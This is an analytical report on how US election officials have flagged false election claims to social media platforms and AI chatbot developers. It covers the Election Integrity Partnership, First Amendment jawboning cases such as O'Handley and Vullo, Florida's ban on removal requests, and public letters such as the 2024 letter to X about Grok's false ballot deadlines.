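The removal rate also depends on whether copies are counted. Suppose an election office flags 100 posts and the platform removes 98. Researchers then search for the same claims and find 180 copies, none of which the platform has acted on. The removal rate is 98% if only the flagged posts are counted and 35% if all 280 posts are. The partnership did search for copies, and a single ticket could contain hundreds of links.

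The two groups also counted differently. California reported its own success in an award application that did not list the posts. The partnership used the same program for every link and described its method and its weaknesses. Its figure is better evidence of how platforms treated false election claims in general. California's figures are closer to what a state office can expect when it flags a short list of plain errors, although the 77% from 2020 is a safer guide than the 98%.

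Neither record shows how many voters the removals helped. The program checked the links more than a month after the election, so a post that came down on November 20 counted the same as one that came down before anyone saw it. About half of the tickets on voting procedure involved posts with fewer than 1,000 likes, shares and other reactions, and 11% involved posts with more than 100,000. Removing one widely shared post early could matter far more than removing dozens that got little attention. California's application cited the state's record turnout right after its removal figure, but turnout rose across the country in 2018, and the office had no comparison group.

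### The case against flagging

In November 2023, Republicans on two House committees argued that the partnership had helped the government censor Americans. According to Fox News, a 103-page staff report from the Judiciary Committee used internal emails to show the partnership working with CISA and technology companies to suppress speech. The Maine Wire, a conservative news site, quoted one email in which a member wrote that the partnership was created "at the request of DHS/CISA." (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.)

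Critics also objected to the quality of the work. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Bishop Uncover New Evidence of DHS, Big Tech Collaborating* (2023) acknowledged that some tickets were about tweets that gave a wrong registration deadline, and that analysts sometimes checked claims with the local election authority. But it objected that the analysts often relied on news stories or on fact-checkers the committee considered partisan, and that they flagged whatever someone "happened to stumble across."

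The Election Integrity Partnership had already answered many of these charges in a public statement. It said that CISA sent it no examples of false posts, that it sent none to platforms on the agency's behalf, and that the platforms made every decision. It had invited both national party committees to submit reports. The Democrats sent four, and the Republicans did not reply. It also described a case in which Democratic groups had shared a graphic with the wrong deadlines for requesting mail ballots in Maryland. The partnership alerted the Democratic National Committee, and Facebook acted on the posts after someone else reported them. The partnership argued that most false claims about the 2020 election spread through right-wing accounts, so most of its tickets involved those accounts. *Center for Internet Security cites nonpartisan role assisting states on election disinformation* (Mitchell,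 2023) reported that the center also defended its work as nonpartisan.

The two accounts of CISA's role conflict less than they first appear to. According to the partnership's own report, the idea came from four Stanford students who were volunteer interns at CISA, and Stanford consulted the agency before starting. The report also says that a unit of CISA helped officials report posts. CISA was clearly involved, but the partnership's analysts found most of the posts themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CISA was choosing targets for them.

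The critics' objection to how posts were selected is stronger. The partnership's report acknowledges that its data reflect the biases of the people who could open tickets, and that the partnership watched swing states more closely than others. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of tickets. Some of the claims in the other tickets had spread too little to attract a fact-checker, and some could not easily be proved false. The tickets were a reasonable basis for research, but a weak one for asking a company to remove someone's post.

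A California case shows the danger more clearly. On November 12, 2020, the conservative commentator Rogan O'Handley tweeted that California should audit every ballot and called the state a "culprit" in election fraud. According to the complaint in his lawsuit, the secretary of state had hired a consulting firm with close ties to the Democratic Party for a $35 million voter information campaign, and the firm included the tweet in a daily briefing on misinformation. The secretary of state's office then reported the tweet to Twitter, objecting that O'Handley ignored the audits California already conducts. Twitter labeled the tweet as disputed.

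O'Handley lost in court, but the office still showed poor judgment. His tweet criticized the office that reported it and did not give a wrong voting date or polling place. The office could have answered in public by explaining how its audits work. An office can avoid most such disputes by flagging only false voting information and accounts that impersonate election officials. It could also publish a log of its requests. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CalMatters that California should do this work "publicly and not behind the scenes."

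### How the channels closed

Reporting a false post works only if the platform has a rule against it and someone to read the report. In 2022 and 2023, platforms cut back on both. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff within weeks, including many people who handled harmful content. The company, by then called X, cut more of its election staff in 2023. In June of that year, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 presidential election.

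Political pressure grew at the same time. In July 2023, a federal judge ordered parts of the Biden administration to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech. The Supreme Court later threw out that order without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Maryland Matters' *How U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson helped derail a fight* recounts a hearing soon after the judge's ruling, at which Johnson, then a Louisiana congressman, pressed the homeland security secretary on what counts as disinformation, asking, "Who determines what's inaccurate?" Officials can check a claim about a registration deadline against the law, but no statute sets out how to judge a claim about fraud.

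House committees demanded the research partnership's records and questioned its leaders. Team members, including students, received threatening messages. Stamos left his position as director of the Stanford center in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*. The partnership worked on the 2022 midterms but not the 2024 election.

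The federal part of the system ended in early 2025. CISA put on leave employees who had worked on false election information, paused its election security work for a review and ended its funding for EI-ISAC. Officials lost EI-ISAC's threat warnings and a place to report false posts. A clerk who finds a fake election website can still report it, but may no longer learn that the same person has built one for a neighboring county.

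No national service appears to have replaced this system in time for the 2026 midterms. Officials could still use the ordinary report buttons or call someone they knew at a company, which favors large states over small counties. Many spoke directly to voters instead. The Orange County Register's *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (2026) described county officials in California answering false claims themselves. Orange County's registrar, Bob Page, gave a tour of the county's election facility in May and explained how it handles ballots. The California Secretary of State's *Election Cybersecurity* page offers voters fact sheets on how the state protects elections and what happens to a ballot after they cast it. These approaches don't need a platform's cooperation, but they can't remove a fake account that is collecting Social Security numbers.

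### Whether flagging can work for chatbots

Officials can still report some AI misinformation to platforms by sending the link to a deepfake or to one of Grok's public replies on X. The result depends on whether the company still has a relevant rule and enough staff to apply it.

Private chatbot conversations are much harder to report than public posts. In 2020, the Kentucky board, the Stanford student and Facebook could all look at the same page. If a voter tells a clerk that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, but the clerk gets the right one when testing it, the clerk has only the voter's account or perhaps a screenshot. Some chatbots let users create a link to a saved conversation, which proves what the chatbot wrote but doesn't show how many other people got the same answer.

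A chatbot's mistake also leaves no post to take down, so the developer has to find out why it happened. An outdated source and a mix-up between two counties need different fixes. Even a good fix helps only people who ask later. The developer might be able to find users who already got the wrong date, but the election office can't.

When a clerk checks whether a chatbot has been fixed, ten tests can easily miss an error that appears in 12% of conversations. The clerk would need 24 correct answers in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A useful report would include the exact question, the full answer, the date, the chatbot's name and version, a link to the official rule, and how often the error appeared, such as in three of 25 new conversations.

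In other ways, chatbot errors are better suited to flagging than posts were. A wrong deadline is the kind of plain error that platforms were most willing to remove. Correcting a chatbot doesn't delete anyone's post, so it avoids much of what the partnership's critics objected to. Officials would still need restraint, because a secretary of state who asked a developer to make its chatbot describe the state's handling of an election more favorably would repeat California's mistake with O'Handley.

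The main thing missing is a public portal, like Twitter's, where a verified election office could report a chatbot's wrong answer and get a reply. No major developer appears to offer one. Chatbots have feedback buttons, but these are for all users, and a complaint from a county clerk probably looks like any other. Microsoft announced a web page in 2024 where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on its services, but that is a different problem from chatbots giving wrong answers.

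Separate portals at each company would not be enough for small offices, which would have to test chatbots from half a dozen developers and report wrong answers to each one. A shared desk like EI-ISAC could collect their reports, repeat the questions that produced the wrong answers, and notice when a dozen counties were seeing the same error. It would need money from states or a nonprofit now that federal funding has ended. Without such a desk, officials have to improvise, as five secretaries of state did in 2024 when they wrote an open letter to Musk after Grok gave voters false ballot deadlines.

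## When a request to a company is lawful

The First Amendment allows election officials to try to persuade a company to take down a post or change a chatbot's answers, but not to coerce it. Lawyers often call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. Officials rarely state a threat outright, so courts have to decide when a request contains one.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect the morals of young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent notices to a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing books and magazines it considered objectionable for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place*. In the notices, the commission asked for the distributor's "cooperation," usually added that it had a duty to recommend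 prosecutions, and mentioned that the police had the lists too. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops.

Rhode Island argued that Silverstein had been free to ignore this advice. Ignoring it would have broken no law, but the Court found that he had not complied voluntarily. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them, the justices wrote. The commission's own lack of power to punish him made no difference. The Court still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately if they were genuinely trying to help the distributor obey a valid law.

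In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an official with much more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 and told them her department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA.

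The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show that, in context, a company could reasonably have understood the official's conduct as a threat to use government power against it, and that the official meant to punish or suppress speech. An official who offers to overlook a company's violation can coerce it as much as one who threatens to prosecute it.

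Lower courts have often looked at four factors. The Congressional Research Service lists the official's tone and choice of words, and whether the official has regulatory authority. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* adds any reference to consequences and the recipient's response. None of the four is decisive, so a courteous tone doesn't make a threat lawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in the NRA's case to stress that they are only "guideposts," SCOTUSblog reported.

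The ruling let the NRA's suit continue, but the Court did not find that Vullo had done what the NRA alleged. An appeals court dismissed the suit again in 2025, according to a news report cited in the online encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

### California's message about O'Handley

Election officials have a closer precedent in the case of Rogan O'Handley, whose tweet California reported to Twitter in November 2020. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, decided the case in 2023, a year before the Supreme Court decided Vullo.

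California sent its message through Twitter's portal five days after the tweet. Besides making the complaint about audits, the state objected that the tweet "creates disinformation and distrust among the general public." It did not explicitly ask Twitter to remove the tweet. O'Handley alleged that the message amounted to a removal request, given the state's earlier dealings with Twitter, but the court found that he would lose even if that were true. Twitter labeled the tweet, limited other users' access to it, and gave his account a strike. After he received four more strikes in early 2021 for other posts about the election, Twitter suspended him. It restored his account in December 2022.

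O'Handley sued both Twitter and California's secretary of state, Shirley Weber. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so to win against Twitter he had to show that its conduct counted as government action. The court used a two-step test to decide whether it did.

At the first step, the court asked whether Twitter had either exercised a right the state created or enforced a rule the state imposed. Twitter had done neither, because its power to label tweets and suspend accounts came from its agreement with users, and it was enforcing its own rules. The court could perhaps have stopped there, but its earlier decisions were inconsistent about whether a plaintiff must pass this step, so it went on to the second step.

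The second step was to decide whether Twitter could fairly be described as a state actor. O'Handley argued that the state was so closely connected to Twitter's decision that the decision was really the state's. The court compared his case with an older one in which a deputy county attorney threatened to prosecute a telephone company for carrying a dial-in message service. California, by contrast, had not threatened Twitter or offered it anything in return for acting. O'Handley also argued that Twitter and the state had acted jointly, but the court required much deeper involvement for that, as when Las Vegas police trained a casino's security guards and authorized them to issue citations. California had only supplied information, and Twitter's employees decided what to do with it.

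O'Handley pointed to California's figure that companies had removed 98% of the posts it reported. The judges concluded that this showed only that the state and the companies both wanted to limit misleading election information. A company might approve 98 of 100 requests because it fears the state or because 98 of the posts plainly break its rules, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Refusals are better evidence of a company's independence. The court did not discuss the seven requests on which Twitter took no action in 2020, but they are hard to reconcile with Twitter following orders.

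Weber's office was undoubtedly part of the state, so the claim against her depended on whether the message itself was lawful. The court held that it was. The office had no enforcement power over Twitter and had made no threat, and Twitter had set up the portal because it wanted reports from outsiders. The court treated the message as the government's own speech, which officials may send privately to a company as well as publish. Reporting a tweet was therefore not punishment. O'Handley also claimed that the office singled out conservatives, but he named no liberals whose false tweets it had ignored.

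The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Weber* (2024). YouTube had removed a video about election integrity by Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, after California's office contacted the company. Judicial Watch argued that the office had gone beyond speech by calling the video misleading and using a "dedicated pathway" to get it removed. The judges held that *O'Handley* settled the matter because YouTube had applied its own policies. They ruled five months after the Supreme Court decided *Vullo*, which suggests that *O'Handley* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit. But the ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges did not discuss *Vullo*.

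### When a polite request carries a threat

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the Vullo decision should have changed more than it did. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), she argues that courts have underestimated how easily an official can pressure a company that carries other people's speech.

A company has little reason to resist an official's request to remove someone else's post. In the Rhode Island case, the justices noted that a distributor who stops selling a few titles probably loses too little money to go to court. A platform with 300 million users loses even less by deleting one tweet, but it may have a lot to lose from angering a state, so even a vague threat may be enough to make it comply. And because officials don't have to publish their emails or phone calls as they would a new regulation, the person who wrote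 the post may never learn that an official asked for its removal.

Two cases that Lakier describes show that an official may not need to say much for a request to count as coercion. In one, the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company that the message of a religious group's anti-gay billboards was unwelcome, and reminded the company of the "substantial economic benefits" it got from its billboards there. The borough president had no direct authority over the company, but in 2003 an appeals court let the group's suit proceed. In the other, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged two credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site, and mentioned federal laws that he had no power to enforce. The companies denied that he had coerced them, but an appeals court ruled against him in 2015.

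Election officials can have the same kind of indirect power. A secretary of state usually can't fine an AI developer, but may advise legislators who are writing an AI bill, work closely with an attorney general who can sue, or be running for governor. A developer's lawyers will probably consider all this even when an official's email is friendly.

The O'Handley opinion has weak points. The Ninth Circuit answered the argument that a regulator's request is inherently intimidating by citing the appeals court ruling in Vullo's favor, which the Supreme Court threw out the following year. It also reasoned that Twitter was free to ignore California's request, much as Rhode Island had argued about Silverstein. Lakier also objects to a passage suggesting that pressure must "overwhelm" a company before it counts as coercion.

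That passage, however, concerned whether a state's incentives could turn Twitter's decision into the state's own. When the court judged California's conduct, it looked for a threat, which is closer to what the Supreme Court later required. Silverstein got repeated notices, reminders about prosecution and visits from the police, while Twitter got one message about O'Handley from an office that could not punish the company. O'Handley would probably lose under the newer test too.

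If every request from a powerful official counted as a threat, a governor could not tell a platform that a post gave the wrong election date. Companies can find an official's reasons convincing, and officials often know things about elections that companies do not. In the Rhode Island case, an authors' group asked the Supreme Court to forbid official lists of objectionable books even when no threat came with them, but the Court did not do so. In 2024 it again required coercion. Lakier accepts that much informal pressure is lawful and that some of it makes powerful companies more responsive to the public.

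The objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about future cases than as proof that the court decided O'Handley's case wrongly. An official who relies on that decision should be able to point to more than polite wording. It also helps if the request is a single report of a specific error and nothing else is at stake between the office and the company.

### What Murthy v. Missouri left open

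In 2024, the Supreme Court had a chance to settle how these rules apply to social media in Murthy v. Missouri. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms. The appeals court had taken a much stricter view than the Ninth Circuit. According to Lakier, it held that removal requests from the FBI were coercive because of the agency's inherent authority, however politely agents worded them. It also ruled against federal health officials, even without coercion, because platforms relied on their advice about false medical claims. A court that took this approach to state officials might object to a clerk's factual correction.

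The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether any official had broken the law. To get a court order against future conduct, plaintiffs must show that the defendant is likely to harm them and that the order would help. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that most of the plaintiffs could not trace the removal of their posts to anything the government had said. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. Even the plaintiff with the strongest evidence of past harm could not show a substantial risk of future harm.

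The case then went back to Louisiana, where the Trump administration, now the defendant, settled it in March 2026. The Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA for ten years from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to get the plaintiffs' protected posts removed or suppressed. It also bars them from dictating the companies' moderation decisions about those posts. Judge Terry Doughty signed the decree, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026).

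The decree does not restrain any state or local election official, and it does not cover chatbots. Missouri and Louisiana were plaintiffs, so they can enforce it against the federal government, as the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* points out. Even the three federal bodies may give platforms information and tell them a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat. CISA could lawfully pass on a report about a false voting date, although it has stopped doing that work.

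The decree states that it is not an admission, and the court's approval was not a finding that the Biden administration censored Americans, although some supporters have presented the settlement as proof that it did. DiResta argues that the two sides no longer really disagreed, because the new administration shared the plaintiffs' account of events. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, having worked at the Stanford center that helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, but the text of the decree supports the point.

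### Florida's ban on removal requests

A state can forbid its officials to make requests that the First Amendment allows. The Florida Statutes' *Government-directed content moderation of social media platforms prohibited* (2023) bars state and local government employees from asking a social media platform to remove content or accounts, and from having an agreement or "working relationship" with a platform for content moderation. California, by contrast, created an office to do this kind of work.

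The law has four exceptions:

- Officials may manage the government's own accounts, which includes reporting accounts that impersonate an agency, officer or salaried employee.
- They may seek the removal of content that pertains to a crime or to a violation of Florida's public records law.
- They may seek the removal of an account on the same grounds.
- They may contact a platform as part of an investigation or inquiry related to preventing imminent injury, death or property damage.

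A county elections office in Florida could therefore report a fake page that used its name. If a confused resident posted the wrong registration deadline, the office probably could not ask the company to remove the post, but it could publish the right date or reply to the post. A lie meant to keep people from voting might fall under the exception for crimes, depending on whether it broke a criminal law. The office would have to work that out quickly, perhaps a few days before an election.

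Florida's law probably does not stop an official from reporting a chatbot's mistake. The law defines a social media platform as a service where users create "online communities or groups" to share content, which doesn't describe a private conversation with a chatbot. Asking a developer to correct an answer is also different from asking it to remove content. Grok's public replies on X are a harder case because X is clearly a social media platform. A Florida official could reduce the risk by telling the company the correct rule without asking it to delete the reply.

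### Three requests to an AI developer

None of the court decisions described here involved a chatbot, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Officials should not assume the answers are unprotected, since the Supreme Court ruled against Rhode Island without deciding which of the listed books the Constitution protected.

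Suppose a chatbot tells voters that registration closes on October 12, when the real deadline is October 5. The secretary of state's office emails the developer a copy of the wrong answer, the correct date and a link to the statute, and asks for a correction. This is the safest of the three requests because the developer can check the date itself, the office is not trying to silence an opinion, and no one's post is removed. The developer also has its own reasons to want the right date.

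Even this request would create a legal risk if the email mentioned that the secretary was advising legislators on a bill to fine AI companies, because the developer could reasonably read that as a threat. Mentioning the bill would have no benefit, since it wouldn't make the deadline in the email any more accurate.

The second request is for a referral, such as a line telling users to confirm voting information with their county election office. It is nearly as safe, because it asks the developer to add information without changing the rest of the answer. Forcing a company to add the message would raise different legal questions. Lakier treats pressure to promote speech separately from pressure to suppress it, and a state that required the message would also have to comply with the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

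An official should ask for referrals only on questions about matters such as dates, polling places and eligibility. If a user asks whether the secretary of state handled the last election well, sending that user to the secretary's website would replace an independent answer with the secretary's own account. The problem is worse if the secretary is running for office and appears prominently on the site.

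The riskiest request is for a developer to make its chatbot refuse a whole class of political prompts, such as any request to write about election fraud. That would block lies, but also a student's essay about a real fraud case, a comedian's sketch and a losing candidate's complaint. The request resembles a notice Silverstein received in Rhode Island, which told him to use the list as a guide to similar publications not on it. A distributor who has to guess what the government dislikes will tend to remove too much, and a developer might do the same.

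Under the O'Handley decision, even this request is probably lawful if the official makes no threat and offers no reward. But the official would be trying to stop people from producing certain speech, so a court would have more reason to look for hidden pressure. An official worried about fakes could make a narrower request, such as asking the developer to enforce its own rule against forging official election notices. That would leave users free to criticize how the state runs its elections.

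Whether a request is lawful can also depend on who sends it. A developer has little to fear from a county clerk, but the same request from an attorney general who is investigating the company could sound like an offer to settle. Attorneys general may enforce the law against AI developers, just as Vullo was free to pursue real insurance violations, but they can't offer to drop a case if the developer blocks criticism of the state. The safest course is to have the election office send requests about voting information and to keep those requests separate from investigations.

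A user whose prompt is refused by a chatbot would have trouble challenging an official's improper request to the developer in court. After Murthy, the user would need evidence that the chatbot refused because of the official's request and not because of the developer's own policy. To get an order against future requests, the user would also need evidence that this was likely to happen again. Officials may therefore face few lawsuits over what they ask AI developers to do, and a coercive request could go unnoticed unless the office or the company makes it public.

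## Public letters to AI developers

On August 5, 2024, five secretaries of state wrote an open letter to Elon Musk about a false answer Grok had given about ballot deadlines. Sixteen days later, X told them that Grok would start sending people with election questions to an official website. A Guardian article reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024) called this "a victory for the secretaries." The redirect was a gain, but Grok had stopped giving the false answer before the secretaries sent the letter.

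### From the false answer to the link

Biden left the race on July 21. Within hours, people were sharing a Grok post that began "The ballot deadline has passed for several states" and listed Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. But all nine states could still change the presidential candidates on their ballots, as the secretaries explained in their letter (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Pennsylvania, for example, had until August 27 to give counties the candidates' names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk*.

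Only X's paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, and it came with a disclaimer to verify its answers. But anyone could see screenshots of the false answer, and the secretaries wrote that it reached millions of people this way. The screenshots also gave officials a public copy of the error, which they rarely have with chatbots. The Guardian reported that Minnesota's office began getting requests to fact-check the posts.

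A group of the secretaries and NASS first contacted X privately to report the error, according to a passage from the same newspaper quoted by the blogger Kip Currier. Minnesota's Steve Simon, who led the effort, told The Washington Post that the company's reaction was a "shoulder shrug." Axios repeated the remark in *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say*. Grok kept giving the false answer until July 31, ten days after Biden withdrew.

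In the open letter, the secretaries urged X to direct Grok users to CanIVote.org, NASS's voting information site, whenever they asked about US elections. X confirmed receiving the letter the same day, Simon's office told the television station KARE 11. On August 21, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada told the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) that Grok would now direct people to Vote.gov, a federal website, if their questions contained election-related terms.

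### What the letter changed

The letter cannot have caused the correction, which came five days earlier. The private reports may have helped, and so may press coverage. Quartz noted that Reuters had reported by July 30 that no deadline had passed. X may also have noticed the error itself. Without an account from X, it is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right.

The evidence that the letter led to the referral is much better. The secretaries had asked for this kind of change, X made it within weeks, and a senior employee then told Simon's office about it directly. The letter is the most likely reason X added the link in August, though X could have been planning to add one before November anyway.

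The secretaries had asked for a site run by their own association, but X chose Vote.gov, which the federal government runs with two of its agencies, the Election Assistance Commission and CISA. The secretaries welcomed the change and called both sites trustworthy. The difference was probably small for voters in 2024, since either site could lead them to the right local office. It matters more now that federal agencies have withdrawn from much of this work, because state officials have no control over the information on Vote.gov.

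*Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported that a new line above Grok's answer sent users to Vote.gov for accurate, current information about the election. Grok still answered the question. If the link had existed on July 21, a user could still have read the false list of nine states below it, and anyone taking a screenshot could have cropped the link out.

Neither website would have helped much with that question either. They mainly help people register and find their polling place or election office, while the false answer was about when a party can replace its candidate. So the secretaries won a remedy for a different kind of error from the one they were complaining about. It may have been the more useful remedy, though. The mistake about Harris would not have kept anyone from voting, as the passage Currier quoted pointed out, but a wrong registration deadline could.

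Fernando reported that people were also using Grok to flood X with made-up images of candidates, including Harris and Donald Trump, and that the referral did not seem to address this. The secretaries had not mentioned the images in their letter, so X had not refused a request to act on them. But at least one signer, Washington's Steve Hobbs, was worried about deliberate fakes. KNKX's *A chatbot spread falsehood about WA elections* (2024) described him criticizing Musk for sharing an advertisement with a manipulated recording of Harris. The Associated Press reported that the original poster had noted that it was a parody, but Musk had not.

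### Why X may have agreed

Officials had already contacted X privately without making quick progress. The open letter drew press coverage, first from The Washington Post and then, within about a day, from other national and local outlets. Simon concluded that calling out false information "early and often" can force a company to respond. He organized the letter, so he had reason to think so. His advice also doesn't quite match what happened, since the letter came 15 days after the error. Still, X plausibly found a news story harder to ignore than a private complaint.

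The request was also easy to grant. X could add a line of text without retraining Grok or deleting anyone's post, and the secretaries could check the result by asking Grok a question. They also asked X to ensure that voters have accurate information, which no developer can guarantee. If that had been their only request, X could have replied that it was always working on accuracy, and nobody could have disproved it.

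The secretaries could show that their request to X was reasonable and practical, because OpenAI had already arranged with NASS for ChatGPT to send users to CanIVote.org. They also quoted Musk's 2022 promise that the platform would become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world."

CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* (2024) called the five signers bipartisan and noted that four were Democrats. The fifth, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, was a Republican known for resisting Trump's attempts to interfere with Philadelphia's 2020 results. The chief election officials of Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas, all Republicans, did not sign, although their states were also on Grok's list. Because the false answer was about whether the Democratic candidate could appear on the ballot, a letter from all nine states would have been much harder to dismiss as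 partisan.

A single case cannot show which of these features mattered. X might also have added the link after a letter from five Democrats, or after a second phone call.

### What the letter left out

The secretaries used the word "immediately" but set no date for a reply, asked no questions that X had to answer and mentioned no penalty. Because they made no threat, they came nowhere near breaking the law on coercion, but X also lost nothing by taking sixteen days or choosing a different website.

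In another case, the European Commission, which can fine large platforms, got a bigger change. It asked for information after the nonprofit AI Forensics found factual errors in 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions. Microsoft and Google then made their chatbots refuse election questions, AI Forensics said in ABC News' *New York AG Letitia James warns tech giants against allowing election-related misinformation*. The secretaries' modest request arguably served voters better, because voters got a link to an official source and could still ask their questions.

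Nobody seems to have measured how well the referral worked. Simon promised to keep monitoring Grok but does not seem to have published any results. X did not announce how often the link appeared or how many people clicked on it. The link depended on election-related terms, so a question such as "Can Harris still replace Biden in Ohio?" might not have triggered it, depending on which words X had listed.

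An election office could test this in an afternoon by asking 20 voting questions, half of them without obvious words such as "vote" or "election," and counting how often the link appears. Repeating the test after each major update would show whether the developer had dropped the link. Such checks are worth doing even with companies that favor referrals. In tests from fall 2025 to early 2026, the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Those tests did not cover Grok, so it is unclear how often Grok still refers voters anywhere.

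### Letters since the Grok case

No secretary of state appears to have sent an AI developer a public letter about elections in 2025 or 2026. Attorneys general have written several letters to AI companies since the Grok case, mostly about other subjects.

The most similar later letter came from New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who wrote to ten social media and AI companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, later in the 2024 campaign. James was mainly concerned about people using AI tools to make deceptive content, and asked for a meeting and for written answers about the companies' policies. The letter did not mention any duty to comply, but ABC News observed that a request from an attorney general always carries the possibility of enforcement. There is no clear public record of the companies' replies. The letter's success would also be hard to judge, because James asked for information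 rather than a specific change.

In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' political answers. He complained in his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that three chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rank the past five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor their chatbots' inputs, citing a state consumer protection law and the possible loss of a federal legal shield.

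Bailey's letters were backed by the threat of a penalty, unlike the secretaries' letter, but his complaint was much weaker because a ranking of presidents is an opinion and can't be checked against a statute. Missouri had also spent years in court arguing that federal officials had coerced platforms over speech, and Bailey cited that lawsuit in the same announcement. A developer that changed its chatbot's ranking to satisfy a state prosecutor would be giving in to similar pressure. The outcome of Bailey's letters is also unclear.

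Letters with more signers have dealt with harm to users. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to leading AI companies about children's safety (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). Another coalition asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to commit to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings by January 16, 2026. It also asked them to schedule meetings with two of the states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. States evidently can organize a large bipartisan letter with a deadline and named contacts, but they have not done so for voting information.

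Members of Congress have been more active on elections. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, asked AI companies for public commitments before the midterms, including ways for victims of impersonation to report it. In May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of seven companies, MeriTalk reported. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Lawler (2026), asked what data the companies used to train their models and gave them 30 days to answer. In July, the two wrote to the Trump administration that the companies had replied and conceded the limits of voluntary safeguards. They urged federal agencies to monitor AI threats to the election, according to the Office of Representative Lawler. The deadline may have helped produce the replies, but a reply does not mean the companies changed their chatbots.

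A letter can also come too late to affect an election. On October 20, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that senior Democratic lawmakers wanted platforms and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information. A company that acted sixteen days after that date, the time X took in 2024, would have made the change on November 5, two days after the election.

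Secretaries of state may have written fewer letters because the errors researchers found in 2026 were scattered across states and private conversations, which makes them harder to write about. In 2024, by contrast, Grok produced one false sentence about nine states, and millions of people saw it. Politics may also discourage letters. Tech Policy Press notes that AI companies face attacks from the right over alleged bias against conservatives, which makes anything they do about elections politically risky.

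A letter would still have been appropriate for some of the 2026 errors. In June, five of six models gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature. Arizona's secretary of state could have sent all five developers the same one-page letter with the current statute and the correct date, and noted that Google's model had answered correctly.

### Whether only the successes are remembered

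The Grok letter may be famous because it worked. If officials sent 20 letters and companies granted four of the requests, the success rate would be 20%. But if reporters followed up on all four successes and only one of the 16 failures, someone reading the news would count four successes in five letters, or 80%.

The objection has some merit. Reporters covered James's letter when it went out, but if the companies did nothing, there was no obvious follow-up story. The public record can easily end without showing whether a company replied, as it did with a letter about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The version published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) asked xAI for written answers by August 11. On the day Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska announced a letter on the subject, his office told News From The States that it had not heard back. That was too early to count as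 a refusal, and the article doesn't cover what happened later. xAI had already deleted the instructions it blamed for the posts, so this fix, too, came before the letter.

But this problem affects public letters less than private requests, because public letters are on record from the day they are sent. The Washington Post, CNN and Axios all covered the Grok letter before anyone knew how X would respond. Since 2024, though, state officials have sent AI companies only two public letters about elections. One led to a referral and the other has no known result, so there are far too few letters to estimate a success rate.

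Officials could improve the public record of these letters with little work. An office that publishes a letter could add the company's reply to the same web page, or note after 30 days that none had come. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) could keep a list of letters and replies for all its members. These records would let officials count the letters that went unanswered, and would give companies that had ignored a letter a reason to answer it.

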